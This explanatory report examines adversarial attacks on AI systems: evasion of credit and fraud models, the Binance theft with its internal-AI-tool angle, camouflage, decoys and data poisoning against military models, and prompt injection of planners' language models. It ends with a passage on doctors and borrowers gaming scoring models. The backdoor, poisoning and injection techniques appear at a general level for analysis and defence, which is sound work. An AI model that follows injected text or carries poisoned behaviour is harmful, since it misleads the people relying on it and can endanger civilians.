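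These figures don't measure what a lender would lose, because the formula takes the probability of default from the model under attack. If a risky applicant tricks the model into giving a lower probability, the calculated loss falls while the lender's true position gets worse. The calculated loss rose here because the attack pushed every record towards the wrong answer, making defaulters look safer and good borrowers look riskier, and there were probably many more good borrowers. The 5 per cent increase is therefore better read as a sign that the model had become unreliable than as the cost of an attack.

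Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, asked whether attacks do more damage in difficult economic times. Baviskar took loans made in 2014 and 2015 through Lending Club, an American online lender, and grouped them by the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing. Baviskar then trained a tree-based model for each group and tested the attack on 2,000 loans from each. The attack could change each field by up to 0.1.

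| | Calm markets | Stressed markets |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, no attack | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AUROC, under attack | 0.955 | 0.912 |
| Accuracy, no attack | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy, under attack | 59.4% | 61.6% |
| Expected loss per loan, no attack | $157 | $162 |
| Expected loss per loan, under attack | $491 | $482 |

The paper's main finding is that AUROC fell 1.97 times as far in stressed markets as in calm ones. But expected loss rose slightly more in calm markets, by $334 per loan compared with $320, and accuracy also fell slightly further there. Baviskar attributes the similar dollar figures to offsetting factors, including slightly smaller amounts at risk in the stressed group.

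The perfect scores before the attack are a bigger problem. Zeng and colleagues also trained a model on Lending Club loans, and it scored only 0.308 on a scale where a perfect model gets 1 and random guessing gets about 0.2, so default is evidently hard to predict from a loan application. Baviskar attributes the perfect scores to the sampled fields, which he says happened to separate the two groups very well. More likely, some fields recorded events after the loan began, such as money recovered from a defaulter, that a lender couldn't know about when deciding on an application.

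The paper also reports that, with the cut-off at the middle of the risk scores, attacks raised the share of defaulters missed by 4.1 percentage points in stressed markets and 1.4 points in calm ones. But some of the related figures cannot be right as described. In the calm group, 17.4 per cent of borrowers defaulted, so a lender that flagged only the riskiest 10 per cent of loans would miss at least two fifths of the defaulters. The paper puts the share missed at 2.9 per cent. Lenders have good reason to test their models under recession conditions, but this study is weak evidence that attacks do more damage during a recession.

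### Would the false record pass the checks?

Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to find out how much the design of a test affects its result. They ran the same attack on the same models in several ways. The simplest version ignored all real-world rules. In another, they ran that attack and then threw out every altered record that broke a rule. In a third, they repaired the record after each small step of the attack, for example by recalculating the instalment, which limited the search to changes that worked within the rule. Finally, they combined these repairs with a ban on changing fields outside the attacker's control.

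The table shows how many altered records both satisfied all the rules and changed a neural network's verdict, averaged over three runs.

| Data | Invalid records thrown out afterwards | Records repaired at each step | Repaired, with off-limits fields frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

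On the loan data, the attack fooled the model thousands of times, but about 99.9 per cent of the altered applications were invalid because their fields were inconsistent. A tester who threw out the invalid ones would wrongly conclude that the model was almost perfectly safe. An attack that kept the fields consistent and changed only what a borrower could change produced more than 700 times as many valid applications that fooled the model.

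Freezing some fields made the attack on loans more successful because it prevented inconsistencies that the repair step missed. That step corrected the instalment but could still leave a borrower with more open accounts than total accounts. Freezing the fields that a borrower cannot edit kept those relationships intact, and changing the remaining fields was still enough to fool the model. Freezing fields had the opposite effect on the attack on online payments. Much of the useful information was in columns that only the payment company controlled, so an attacker who could not change them had little success.

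Lenders can therefore check how much a model's decision depends on information that the applicant supplies and nobody verifies. If a lender confirms income with an employer or a bank, an attacker can no longer manipulate that field.

The choice of test could also lead a company to buy the wrong model. In a black-box test on online payments, the neural network held up best and a tree-based model held up worst when the attack ignored the rules for valid records. The order reversed when the team threw out the invalid records. Neither ranking shows which model would do best against an attacker who tried to keep the records valid from the start.

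Adversarial training helped the neural network on all three datasets with realistic rules. On the loan data, it raised the score under the most realistic attack from 0.105 to 0.316, about the same as the ordinary model's score without an attack. Trimming extreme values from the input made no difference there, because a careful attacker doesn't need them.

FraudBench does not estimate what the attacks cost in money. It limits each change to a tenth of the field's standard deviation, but equal changes on that scale can take very different amounts of effort. Overstating an income may take a few seconds, while lowering a debt figure may require paying off a debt. The count of 2,832 includes any verdict that changed, so some may be good borrowers whom the model newly rejected. The results show how easily the model's verdicts can be changed, but a lender would still need to estimate how many applicants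 would try.

### What a lender loses

The expected-loss formula is more useful with the borrowers' true chances of default than with the model's predictions. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 one-year loans of $10,000 each. Borrowers have a 5 per cent chance of default, and the lender loses 60 per cent of the money when one does. The expected loss on each loan is:

0.05 × 0.60 × $10,000 = $300

For all 1,000 loans, that comes to $300,000.

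Now suppose that 20 of the loans go to people who have manipulated their applications and whose true chance of default is 60 per cent. The expected loss on each of their loans is:

0.60 × 0.60 × $10,000 = $3,600

The expected loss is $72,000 on the 20 bad loans and $294,000 on the other 980, or $366,000 in total. That is 22 per cent more than before, although only 2 per cent of the loans went to different borrowers. The lender's model still rates all 1,000 borrowers as ordinary, so the lender would continue to forecast a loss of $300,000 until the loans went bad.

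To recover the extra $66,000, the lender could charge more interest. It cannot tell which borrowers lied, so it has to raise the rate for everyone, and only those who repay will pay it. Leave aside the lender's other costs and its profit, and assume that defaulters pay no interest. Before the attack, 950 borrowers would be expected to repay, and the rate needed to cover the losses would be:

$300,000 / (950 × $10,000) = 3.16 per cent

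After the attack, 939 would be expected to repay:

$366,000 / (939 × $10,000) = 3.90 per cent

An honest borrower would pay about $74 more for the year. The table shows how this changes with the number of bad applicants.

| Bad applicants per 1,000 loans | Expected loss | Rate needed to cover it | Extra interest on a $10,000 loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300,000 | 3.16% | – |
| 5 | $316,500 | 3.34% | $18 |
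| 20 | $366,000 | 3.90% | $74 |
| 50 | $465,000 | 5.04% | $188 |

The result depends heavily on how risky the bad applicants are. Someone who slightly overstates their income may be nearly as likely to repay as anyone else, but a criminal who never intends to repay has a default probability close to 100 per cent, and the lender may recover nothing.

The lender may also be unable to raise its interest rate. If its competitors have not been attacked, its best customers could leave for cheaper loans, and its remaining borrowers would be riskier on average. It would then have to accept a lower profit unless a contract or insurance policy passed the loss to someone else.

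### What honest applicants lose

Higher interest is only one way these attacks can harm honest people. In the example, the 20 bad applicants also took loans that would otherwise have gone to 20 ordinary borrowers. If the lender then set a stricter cut-off, it would turn away more people who would have repaid. Someone refused a loan for this reason may have to use a more expensive lender, and probably won't know that other people's false applications led to the refusal.

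Card customers have a similar problem. In the experiment by Fok and colleagues, five out of six alarms were false before the attack, and almost nine out of ten were false under attack. A bank that made its detector more sensitive to catch the missed frauds would probably stop even more genuine payments.

An attack could also harm honest applicants directly. The accuracy figures from Baviskar's attack on Lending Club loans imply a minimum number. Among the 2,000 calm-market loans, 348 borrowers defaulted, and the model made 812 errors under attack. Even if it misjudged every defaulter, it must also have misjudged at least 464 of the 1,652 borrowers who repaid, or 28 per cent. The doubts about that model's perfect starting score apply here too.

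For this to happen outside an experiment, someone would have to alter honest people's records to make them look risky. A loan applicant has no reason to do that to strangers, but a saboteur might, or a blackmailer who wanted to disrupt a lender's business. Such attackers would probably need access to the lender's computers, and could then do plenty of damage without fooling a model.

Attacks may harm some demographic groups more than others. In the earlier credit study, Baviskar reports that attacks widened the gaps between groups in predicted risk and error rates, but gives no figures for those gaps. A lender that wanted to know who attacks harm would have to compare wrongful refusals across groups as well as add up its own losses.

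### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, calls the theft the biggest hack in the history of cryptocurrency and attributes it to North Koreans. The amount equals almost a fifth of the world's card fraud losses for 2024.

The thieves seem to have started by targeting people rather than AI models. According to Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026), an engineer downloaded a malicious technical test during a fake job interview. The attackers then moved from one developer's device to another until they reached a service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that a tampered software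 download was also involved, and that Binance's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the wallet engineers' devices.

From there the attackers could submit withdrawals that looked legitimate. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that anyone had stolen the private keys, the secret codes that control the wallets.

People disagree about how much AI had to do with the Binance hack. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance that AI is making hacking "so much easier" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). A cybersecurity expert in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* points to Binance's own AI tools, which became part of the hack, and to the risk from security failures in workplace AI. Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because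 Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) emphasizes employees' use of AI to write software.

The expert's explanation, which is about the tools inside Binance, fits the published sequence of events better than Zhao's, which is about the tools that criminals have. Makhana Mornings points out that Binance's report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself.

How much the internal tool mattered depends on whether the thieves could have reached the wallet engineers without it. They already controlled a developer's computer, so they could perhaps have sent convincing messages to colleagues or hidden malicious code in shared software. If so, the tool saved them time. But if the tool had access that the developer lacked, tighter limits on it might have prevented the theft.

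It is also unclear whether this was an adversarial attack in the strict sense. Makhana Mornings describes it as "misuse of an internal AI tool", which could mean that the intruders used the tool as an employee would, or that they turned it against its user by prompt injection. It would therefore be a mistake to count the full $6.3 billion as the cost of fooling a model, but the case does show how much money an AI tool inside a financial company can reach.

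The final loss should be smaller than the amount taken. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion in assets had been frozen or intercepted, according to Binance. Freezing assets stops the thieves from moving them but does not return them. Even if Binance recovered all of that money, it would still lose about $3.5 billion.

Binance promised to cover the losses from an emergency fund and its own money, and EconoTimes reports that it had replaced 98 per cent of the affected token assets by 31 October. Binance also suspended deposits and withdrawals while it checked its systems. Customers who urgently needed to withdraw money during that time could have lost money elsewhere, for instance by missing a payment, even if their Binance balance was safe.

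### Could the damage spread?

A loss spreads when other companies depend on the attacked company or share its weakness. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, argue that automation makes this more likely. In many financial companies, a model's output triggers another automatic step, such as blocking a payment, approving a loan or selling part of an investment portfolio, and people have few chances to intervene. A small error early in the chain can therefore have large effects later.

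The survey also warns about feedback, which occurs when a model learns from its own earlier decisions. If a fraud detector approves a manipulated payment and the cardholder never notices, the payment is recorded as genuine, and the next version of the detector learns to treat similar payments as safe. In lending, the records are also incomplete, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If an attack makes a model overestimate the risk of lending to some group, the lender may collect no evidence that would correct the error.

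A weakness shared by several companies could be more serious than any single company's error. The altered card payments fooled two very different models, which suggests that companies training on similar data could have similar weaknesses. An attacker who found a profitable trick at one lender could try it at others, and they might all lose money in the same months. Banks normally rely on some loans doing well while others do badly, but this protects them less when the same flaw affects all the loans.

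There is little evidence yet of how large such losses could be. *When AI Meets Wall Street* focuses on how the attacks work and does not analyze their broader economic effects, while the credit and fraud experiments each test models in isolation. Binance had enough money to reimburse its customers in full. A smaller exchange might have collapsed after losing $3.5 billion, leaving its customers, and any lenders or funds that kept assets there, to share what remained.

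## What can happen when an opponent deceives a military AI system?

Armed forces expect their enemies to try to deceive them. Before the D-Day landings, the Allies stationed hundreds of dummy vehicles, including balloons painted to look like tanks, across the English Channel from Calais. German analysts saw them in aerial photographs and expected the invasion in the wrong place. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* compares those analysts to an image-recognition model, which also relies on familiar shapes and markings. A model is also vulnerable to small changes that would not fool a person.

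AI now helps armed forces decide what to attack. According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, the US military used a system called Maven in its 2026 war with Iran. Maven searches data from satellites, drones, commercial data brokers and social media for people and objects of interest. The Pentagon reportedly used AI to suggest hundreds of targets, rank them and assess whether attacking them would be legal. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US commanders used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven.

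An opponent could change what a drone's camera sees, corrupt the data that a system like Maven searches, or plant text for a language model to read. An army might then miss an approaching threat, attack civilians or its own troops, or mistake an exercise for preparations for war.

### RAND's attempt to hide a Jeep

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from the American research organisation RAND, makes a detailed case for scepticism about such attacks. The team imagined US forces looking for a valuable enemy object with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. AI would search the data from all three sources, and people would review what it found. The enemy wanted the AI to find nothing. The team assumed that the enemy could not alter data inside American computers, because an intruder with that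 access could do more harm in other ways than by fooling a model.

The first experiment tested how much an attacker needs to know, using a small image classifier that was right 73 per cent of the time without an attack.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
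| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy helped the defender by only ten percentage points. This suggests that an enemy could do serious damage using its own model, if it could get the altered image in front of the target.

That proved much harder outdoors. The team drove a Jeep around a remote desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They had designed colourful patches with full knowledge of the three models that would search the film for the Jeep. When they added the patches to the film digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. Printed patches could cause errors at about 100 feet, such as one Jeep being detected as two objects, but above that height the camera could no longer capture the pattern. To work against a distant surveillance aircraft, a patch might have to be as big as a football field, and the enemy could not control the aircraft's viewing angle.

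Zhang and colleagues also calculated that even if a patch on a moving vehicle worked in 99 per cent of video frames, a model processing 30 frames a second would still detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which is enough to track it. But the calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a patch that fools the model in one will probably fool it in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

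The team got a similar result with radar. When they simulated foot-wide metal reflectors on military vehicles, the model's detection score fell from 57 to 32 per cent. After they retrained the model on images with reflectors, the score rose to 56 per cent. The reflectors also show up as bright spots in a radar image, which would draw attention to whatever the enemy wanted to hide.

For intercepted speech, simple distortions reduced a model's accuracy more than a sophisticated attack did. A model that identified Mandarin speakers was right 82 per cent of the time. A computed change that listeners could not hear reduced its accuracy to 70 per cent, while adding ordinary static reduced it to 56 per cent and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent. The computed change also stopped working once the researchers played the clip into a microphone and sent it by radio. They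 still thought attacks on speech might soon matter in practice, because others had recently fooled speaker-recognition models over the air in quiet laboratories.

The researchers concluded that attacks designed to hide things from AI posed less risk to the US military than academic papers implied, because an enemy usually had cheaper and more reliable tricks. They still recommended that the Pentagon work out who would want to interfere with each system and what it would cost them, keep training data and model parameters secret, and reproduce newly published attacks to see whether they work in the field. They also recommended checking images at several sizes, combining different sensors, and paying for support teams who can spot a failing model and correct it quickly.

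Combining sensors is difficult. The team studied the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Two of the car's three types of sensor failed to recognise her correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds, discarding the record of her movement each time. The team therefore favoured systems that keep tracking an object even when its classification is uncertain.

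A year later, the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, partly agreed. It found that attacks requiring unrestricted access to a model were unlikely to be practical against a well-protected system, and that ordinary hacking might be the larger risk. But it warned that attacks developed on an accessible model can also work on a secret one, that camouflage requires no access to the model, and that existing defences do not work against new kinds of attack.

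### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting pictures of military trucks painted with zebra stripes. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) quotes one blogger who called the paint an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. Ukraine was then attacking Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The stripes resemble the "dazzle" patterns on First World War ships. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media explains that these patterns made it harder for an enemy to judge a ship's speed and heading.

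Todd Humphreys, an engineer quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), said dazzle paint makes a truck look unlike the pictures a model learned from. He expected any particular paint scheme to have "a brief shelf life", because the other side can retrain its model on thousands of images of striped trucks.

The stripes count as evasion even if nobody computed the pattern. It is unclear how well they work. TWZ, a military news site, describes drones whose software recognises and tracks objects and recommends actions to an operator, if there is one. But the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that people still fly battlefield drones remotely. A zebra-striped truck may be easier than a green one for someone watching the video to spot. Paint would also do little to hide a hot engine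 from a thermal camera. The public evidence is mostly photographs and expert opinion, which cannot show whether striped trucks survive more often.

The trucks count against part of RAND's argument. Zhang and colleagues thought a moving vehicle could not feasibly carry an adversarial pattern in its camouflage paint, mainly because a distant camera could not resolve it. But the pattern fills more of the picture as an attack drone flies towards its target. Humphreys's point about retraining does match what Zhang's team found with radar reflectors, and the Russians' choice of plain paint fits the team's prediction that armies would prefer inexpensive tricks.

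If the stripes work, the AI fails to recognise a truck full of ammunition, and the truck reaches the front. Civilians could also be at risk, since RFE/RL reports that the drones destroy trucks on roads that civilian vehicles also use. Quick retraining would defeat the camouflage, but a model that has learned to associate stripes with the Russian army might then mistake a boldly painted civilian truck for a target.

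### Decoys

RAND left decoys out of its study, yet they are the best-documented form of deception in the war in Ukraine. Dummy weapons play a growing role there, according to UNITED24 Media, and footage released by Russia has repeatedly shown drones striking what appear to be valuable targets. In an exercise in Europe in August 2026, soldiers playing the enemy also used inflatable vehicles to distract a US Army brigade's reconnaissance drones, according to DroneXL (2026).

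The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that cheap attack drones and weapons that automatically recognise threats create a need for decoys that are "good enough" rather than perfect, because even an advanced opponent has limited capacity to process what its sensors collect.

In 2024 an Associated Press investigation found that a Russian factory was also making hundreds of decoy drones to overwhelm Ukrainian air defences, alongside drones with especially destructive thermobaric warheads. More recently Russia has fitted some Shahed attack drones with fake air-to-air missiles. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that these make a drone look like an important target, so defenders waste resources on it.

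Failing to distinguish armed drones from unarmed ones can endanger the people below. Suppose 100 drones approach a city, ten of them armed, and the defenders have 60 interceptors, each of which will destroy one drone. If the defenders can tell the drones apart, they can stop all ten armed ones. If they cannot, on average they will stop six and four will get through.

Most of these decoys would fool a person as well as a model, so they do not show that AI is especially easy to fool. AI could still make the problem worse, because if a model mistakes a dummy for a rocket launcher, every copy of it is likely to do the same. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that a flood of false detections could occupy all the human reviewers until their commanders had to ignore the AI. But they also noted that the defender can use each decoy it identifies to train the next version of the model.

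### Corrupted data

False data can affect every decision that draws on it, whereas paint and balloons affect one place at a time. In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco and Sam Bresnick (2026) argue that armies' growing reliance on AI to analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy, and that this could have profound consequences for civilians who use data too. Probasco and Bresnick cite the spread of such systems in the United States, Russia, China and Israel, and reports that Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

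The Iranian example suggests how the damage could spread to civilians. Someone who wanted to mislead Iran's targeting would have a reason to plant false information where commercial models might find it, and civilians use the same models. Similarly, false location records meant for an intelligence agency could end up with a delivery company or an ambulance service that buys data from the same broker. These users could get wrong answers without anyone targeting them, and they would have little chance of finding out why.

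An opponent can also poison military training data before a model is deployed. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from the Lieber Institute, a West Point centre that studies the law of war, describes poisoning as something the United States might do to its adversaries and must expect from them. A surveillance model trained on false terrain data, for example, might misread the ground soldiers must cross.

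A backdoor would be harder to find, because its trigger could be as specific as one marking on a vehicle. According to the National Academies study, it is impossible in practice to test for every trigger. The study recommends software that monitors the running system for unusual behaviour. If the trigger made the model overlook enemy tanks, soldiers would meet them without warning. If it made the model classify friendly vehicles as hostile, an army might fire on its own side.

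RAND recommends responding to a new trick by quickly retraining the system on examples from the battlefield. But according to the National Academies study, an enemy can influence those examples and so nudge the retrained model in the enemy's favor. An army can check the new data carefully, but it will then take longer to respond to the trick that prompted the retraining.

Bad data could lead to a strike on civilians even if the weapon works as intended. For example, false phone locations and social media posts could make an apartment building look like a command post, leading the system to recommend it as a target. If another AI model assesses whether the strike is legal, as the Pentagon reportedly had AI do in Iran, it may rely on the same false records and approve the attack.

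### Text read by planners' models

The military uses Claude to speed up target analysis, produce other intelligence and simulate battlefield scenarios, according to the Brennan Center. A language model in this role may read captured documents, intercepted messages and news reports, some of which the enemy wrote. The model could therefore encounter a prompt injection during routine work.

False claims may be harder to stop than hidden instructions, as they were in the medical experiments by Sakib and colleagues. Checking opinions against a patient's recorded findings helped in those experiments, but an intelligence analyst has less to check against because an enemy can also fake the evidence, for example by moving empty trucks where a satellite will see them.

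IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, warns that such systems could contribute to misidentified targets, more civilian harm or unintended escalation even when a human is formally in control. Escalation might begin when two states are close to war and one uses a language model to summarise thousands of reports about the other's troops. A third party that wants them to fight spreads stories about fuel deliveries and cancelled leave. Each story is weak evidence, but the model treats them as independent and reports that the other state is mobilising. The first state calls up its reserves in response, and the other state then faces a real mobilisation.

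A commander's chance of catching the error depends on time, training and access to other evidence. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep AI users' judgement sharp or to monitor how the tools affected them. A former senior official suggested that the rush to deploy the tools might be the reason. The article also describes growing pressure to find new targets once a war's original list runs out, which leaves less time to question each one. The experiment in which a hostile model misled physicians suggests that expertise alone would not be enough to catch the error, although officers may be more used to suspecting deception than doctors.

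### What armed forces have tested

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called GARD to protect AI against deception. Earlier defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and DARPA wanted defences that would stop whole categories of attack. Researchers from the University of Chicago and companies including IBM and Google built Armory, a public platform where developers could test their models in realistic scenarios.

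DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office as the programme wound down. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, called the defences state of the art. He also described the problem they were meant to solve, a sticker that could make a model mistake a tank for a school bus. Mistaking a school bus for a tank would be worse for civilians.

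GARD did not settle whether attacks would work in a war. DARPA created SABER, its successor in this area, because the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", according to the agency's *SABER* page. Researchers had mostly tested attacks under controlled conditions, so neither the alarming academic results nor RAND's reassuring ones had been properly tested in the field.

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes SABER as a 24-month programme to build a red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would to find its weaknesses. The team will repeatedly run exercises against autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. It can combine methods, as a real enemy might by jamming one sensor, fooling another and hacking the computer that compares their readings.

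The exercises could also test RAND's advice to rely on several sensors. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and a laser scanner, and the aircraft has colour and thermal cameras. A prospective bidder asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough, and DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team would need to consider effects on several sensors.

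SABER's results may take a while. The defence company BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. SABER's stated targets are vehicles and aircraft, so even thorough results would provide little information about Maven or the language model inside it.

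### How much is secret

Armies seldom publish the error rates of the models they use in combat. A list of weaknesses found by a red team would help an enemy, so the most useful results from SABER may stay classified. Zhang and colleagues used public recordings in their speech tests, partly to keep their report unclassified, and they tested small public models instead of the military's.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well the systems now in use resist deception, or whether the Pentagon has fixed the problems that researchers described. There appears to be no public case in which investigators traced civilian deaths to a model that an enemy had deliberately fooled. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that this has not happened, because investigators would need the model's inputs and records as well as the wreckage, and the army that holds those inputs and records may be the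 one facing legal blame.

Secrecy also distorts comparisons between methods of deception. Decoys may dominate the public evidence partly because their successes are easier to see. When a drone hits a dummy, the strike is recorded on video, which either side may publish to embarrass the other. There is no such record when a model overlooks a tank, and an army that has poisoned an opponent's data will want the opponent to go on trusting the data.

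## When is it wrong to fool a model?

The law of war allows armies to trick each other in many ways, so painting stripes on a truck to confuse a drone is not necessarily a crime. Manipulating a model in peacetime is not always a crime either, or even clearly wrong. A doctor who words a record to get a drug approved and a protester who hides from face recognition both change what a model receives to change its output. A security team might call both attackers, but the doctor may be trying to correct the model's mistake and the protester to stay out of prison.

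### Shaping a medical claim

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) covers American health insurance claims as well as altered scans. Doctors and hospitals describe each visit in standard codes, which the insurer uses to decide whether to pay and how much. Insurers increasingly use machine learning to approve claims and look for fraud, so whoever fills in the codes also supplies a model's input.

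Some providers bill for treatment that never took place, or "upcode", which means charging for a related but more expensive service than the one they provided. Some doctors exaggerate how long an anaesthetic lasted. Finlayson and colleagues describe upcoding as rampant and put total medical fraud at $250 billion.

Other cases are harder to judge. Insurers were likely to refuse claims that combined obesity with metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions that raise the risk of heart disease and diabetes. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, therefore advised doctors on its website to bill for the individual conditions, such as high blood pressure, instead of the syndrome when treating patients with obesity. Every code on the claim is true, and an insurer could work out the syndrome from its parts, so the omission hides very little. Leaving out a true code would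 be harder to defend if the insurer had a right to the information and no other way to find it.

Choosing a camera angle raises a similar problem. Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if a model classifies a photograph of it as suspicious. Rotating a picture can change a model's answer, and a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. A doctor who takes ten photographs and submits the only one that the model classifies as suspicious has sent a genuine picture of the right patient, but has withheld the other nine results. One test is whether the doctor would be willing to tell the insurer how they chose the picture, as a doctor who chose the sharpest one would be.

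The camera example was hypothetical. Finlayson wrote in his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) that he could not find any insurer using image models to approve claims. He expected doctors to hesitate to submit another patient's photograph, but thought many would be comfortable rotating a real one or choosing the most favourable. Billing staff were already trying different combinations of codes to see which ones insurers paid for, and some providers were investing in software to do this more systematically. Finlayson argued that even this trial and error counts as an adversarial attack, because somebody is choosing the input to influence the model. But he thought attacks were nowhere near the biggest problem with medical AI.

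### The doctor who rewords a record

The most sympathetic case in the *Science* article involves opioids. After years of overprescribing, American insurers began to refuse some opioid prescriptions on the basis of risk scores from predictive models. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that her patient desperately needs OxyContin, a strong opioid, but expects the model to refuse it. She could add phrases or billing codes that an algorithm has picked out because they guarantee approval. The article leaves open whether she should. A defence of her might go like this:

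1. The refusal would be a mistake, because the patient needs the drug.
2. An appeal would take too long to prevent serious suffering.
3. The doctor states nothing false.
4. A doctor may use any honest means to prevent serious suffering when the official remedy is too slow.

It would follow that she may word the record so that the model approves the drug.

The only evidence that the refusal is a mistake is the doctor's own confidence, and many of the doctors who overprescribed opioids were presumably confident too. Suppose a model refuses 100 prescriptions and is wrong about 20 of them. If the doctors in those 20 cases reword their records, 20 patients get a drug they need. But if half the doctors in the other 80 cases feel just as certain and do the same, 40 patients get an opioid they should not have. This doctor may well be right, but in this example, allowing every confident doctor to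 reword records would endanger twice as many patients as it helped.

Whether an appeal would take too long depends on the patient. Becker's Hospital Review (2026) cites figures showing that consumers appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld their decision in 56 per cent of those appeals. The other 44 per cent is high enough to make an appeal worth trying, although the people who appealed probably had unusually strong cases, and the figures do not show how long they waited. A doctor has time to try an appeal if the patient has three weeks of tablets left, but not if the patient is in agony tonight. Skipping the appeal also harms other patients, because the insurer never learns that its model made a mistake and will go on refusing those whose doctors do not know the right phrase.

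The claim that the doctor states nothing false is weaker than it looks. In the *Science* article's example, changing "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence" in a patient's record moves a hypothetical model's rating of the patient's risk of opioid abuse from high to low. Lumbago is another word for back pain, but psychiatrists long treated alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence as separate diagnoses, with dependence usually the more serious. The next doctor to read the record could therefore draw the wrong conclusion. And the doctor has lied if the computed pattern includes a code for a condition the patient does not have.

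A doctor who swaps a word in the record for a perfect synonym could still deceive the insurer, which relies on the model's output. One test is to imagine a careful human reviewer reading both versions of the record. If the reviewer would approve both, the doctor has only avoided a quirk of the model. If the reviewer would refuse both, the doctor has tricked the insurer into covering something it had decided not to cover. Her disagreement is then with the insurer's policy, which rewording the record doesn't change.

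The defence is strongest when the case is urgent and the doctor uses a true synonym, then reports the faulty refusal afterwards. It is much weaker for routine practice. Yet Finlayson cited research suggesting that a substantial number of physicians thought they had to manipulate claims to provide good care.

### Raising a credit score

Borrowers also adapt to the models that score them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses the word "gaming" for methods that break no rule and involve no dishonesty but bring an unintended advantage. Its example is a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Parents who found out could fill an attic with unread books.

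*Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) gives a similar example from lending, in which applicants open or close credit cards and bank accounts to raise their scores without becoming any more likely to repay. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) mentions both opening extra credit cards and changing jobs for a higher salary as ways to raise a score. An extra card only makes the borrower look more creditworthy, but a higher salary makes them better able to repay, so a lender that treated the new job as manipulation would be punishing people for doing what it wants.

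Some behaviour could be either a real improvement or a way to fool the model. Paying off a credit card is a real improvement if the borrower stays out of debt, but not if they clear the balance the day before the lender checks and borrow the money again the day after.

A borrower who opens a credit card to improve their chances of getting a loan has told no lie, unlike one who overstates their income. Milli, Miller and colleagues note in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) that creditworthy people routinely do such things too. It would be harsh to call them wrongdoers. But gaming can harm other applicants if the lender responds with a stricter rule.

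### How a stricter rule shuts out qualified people

Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game with two players. The lender moves first and publishes a rule. The applicant then decides whether to change anything, knowing what each change would cost. In the version that Milli and colleagues use, f equals 1 if the lender accepts the application and 0 if it rejects it, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing the applicant's details from x to x′. The applicant chooses the x′ that maximises:

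f(x′) − c(x, x′)

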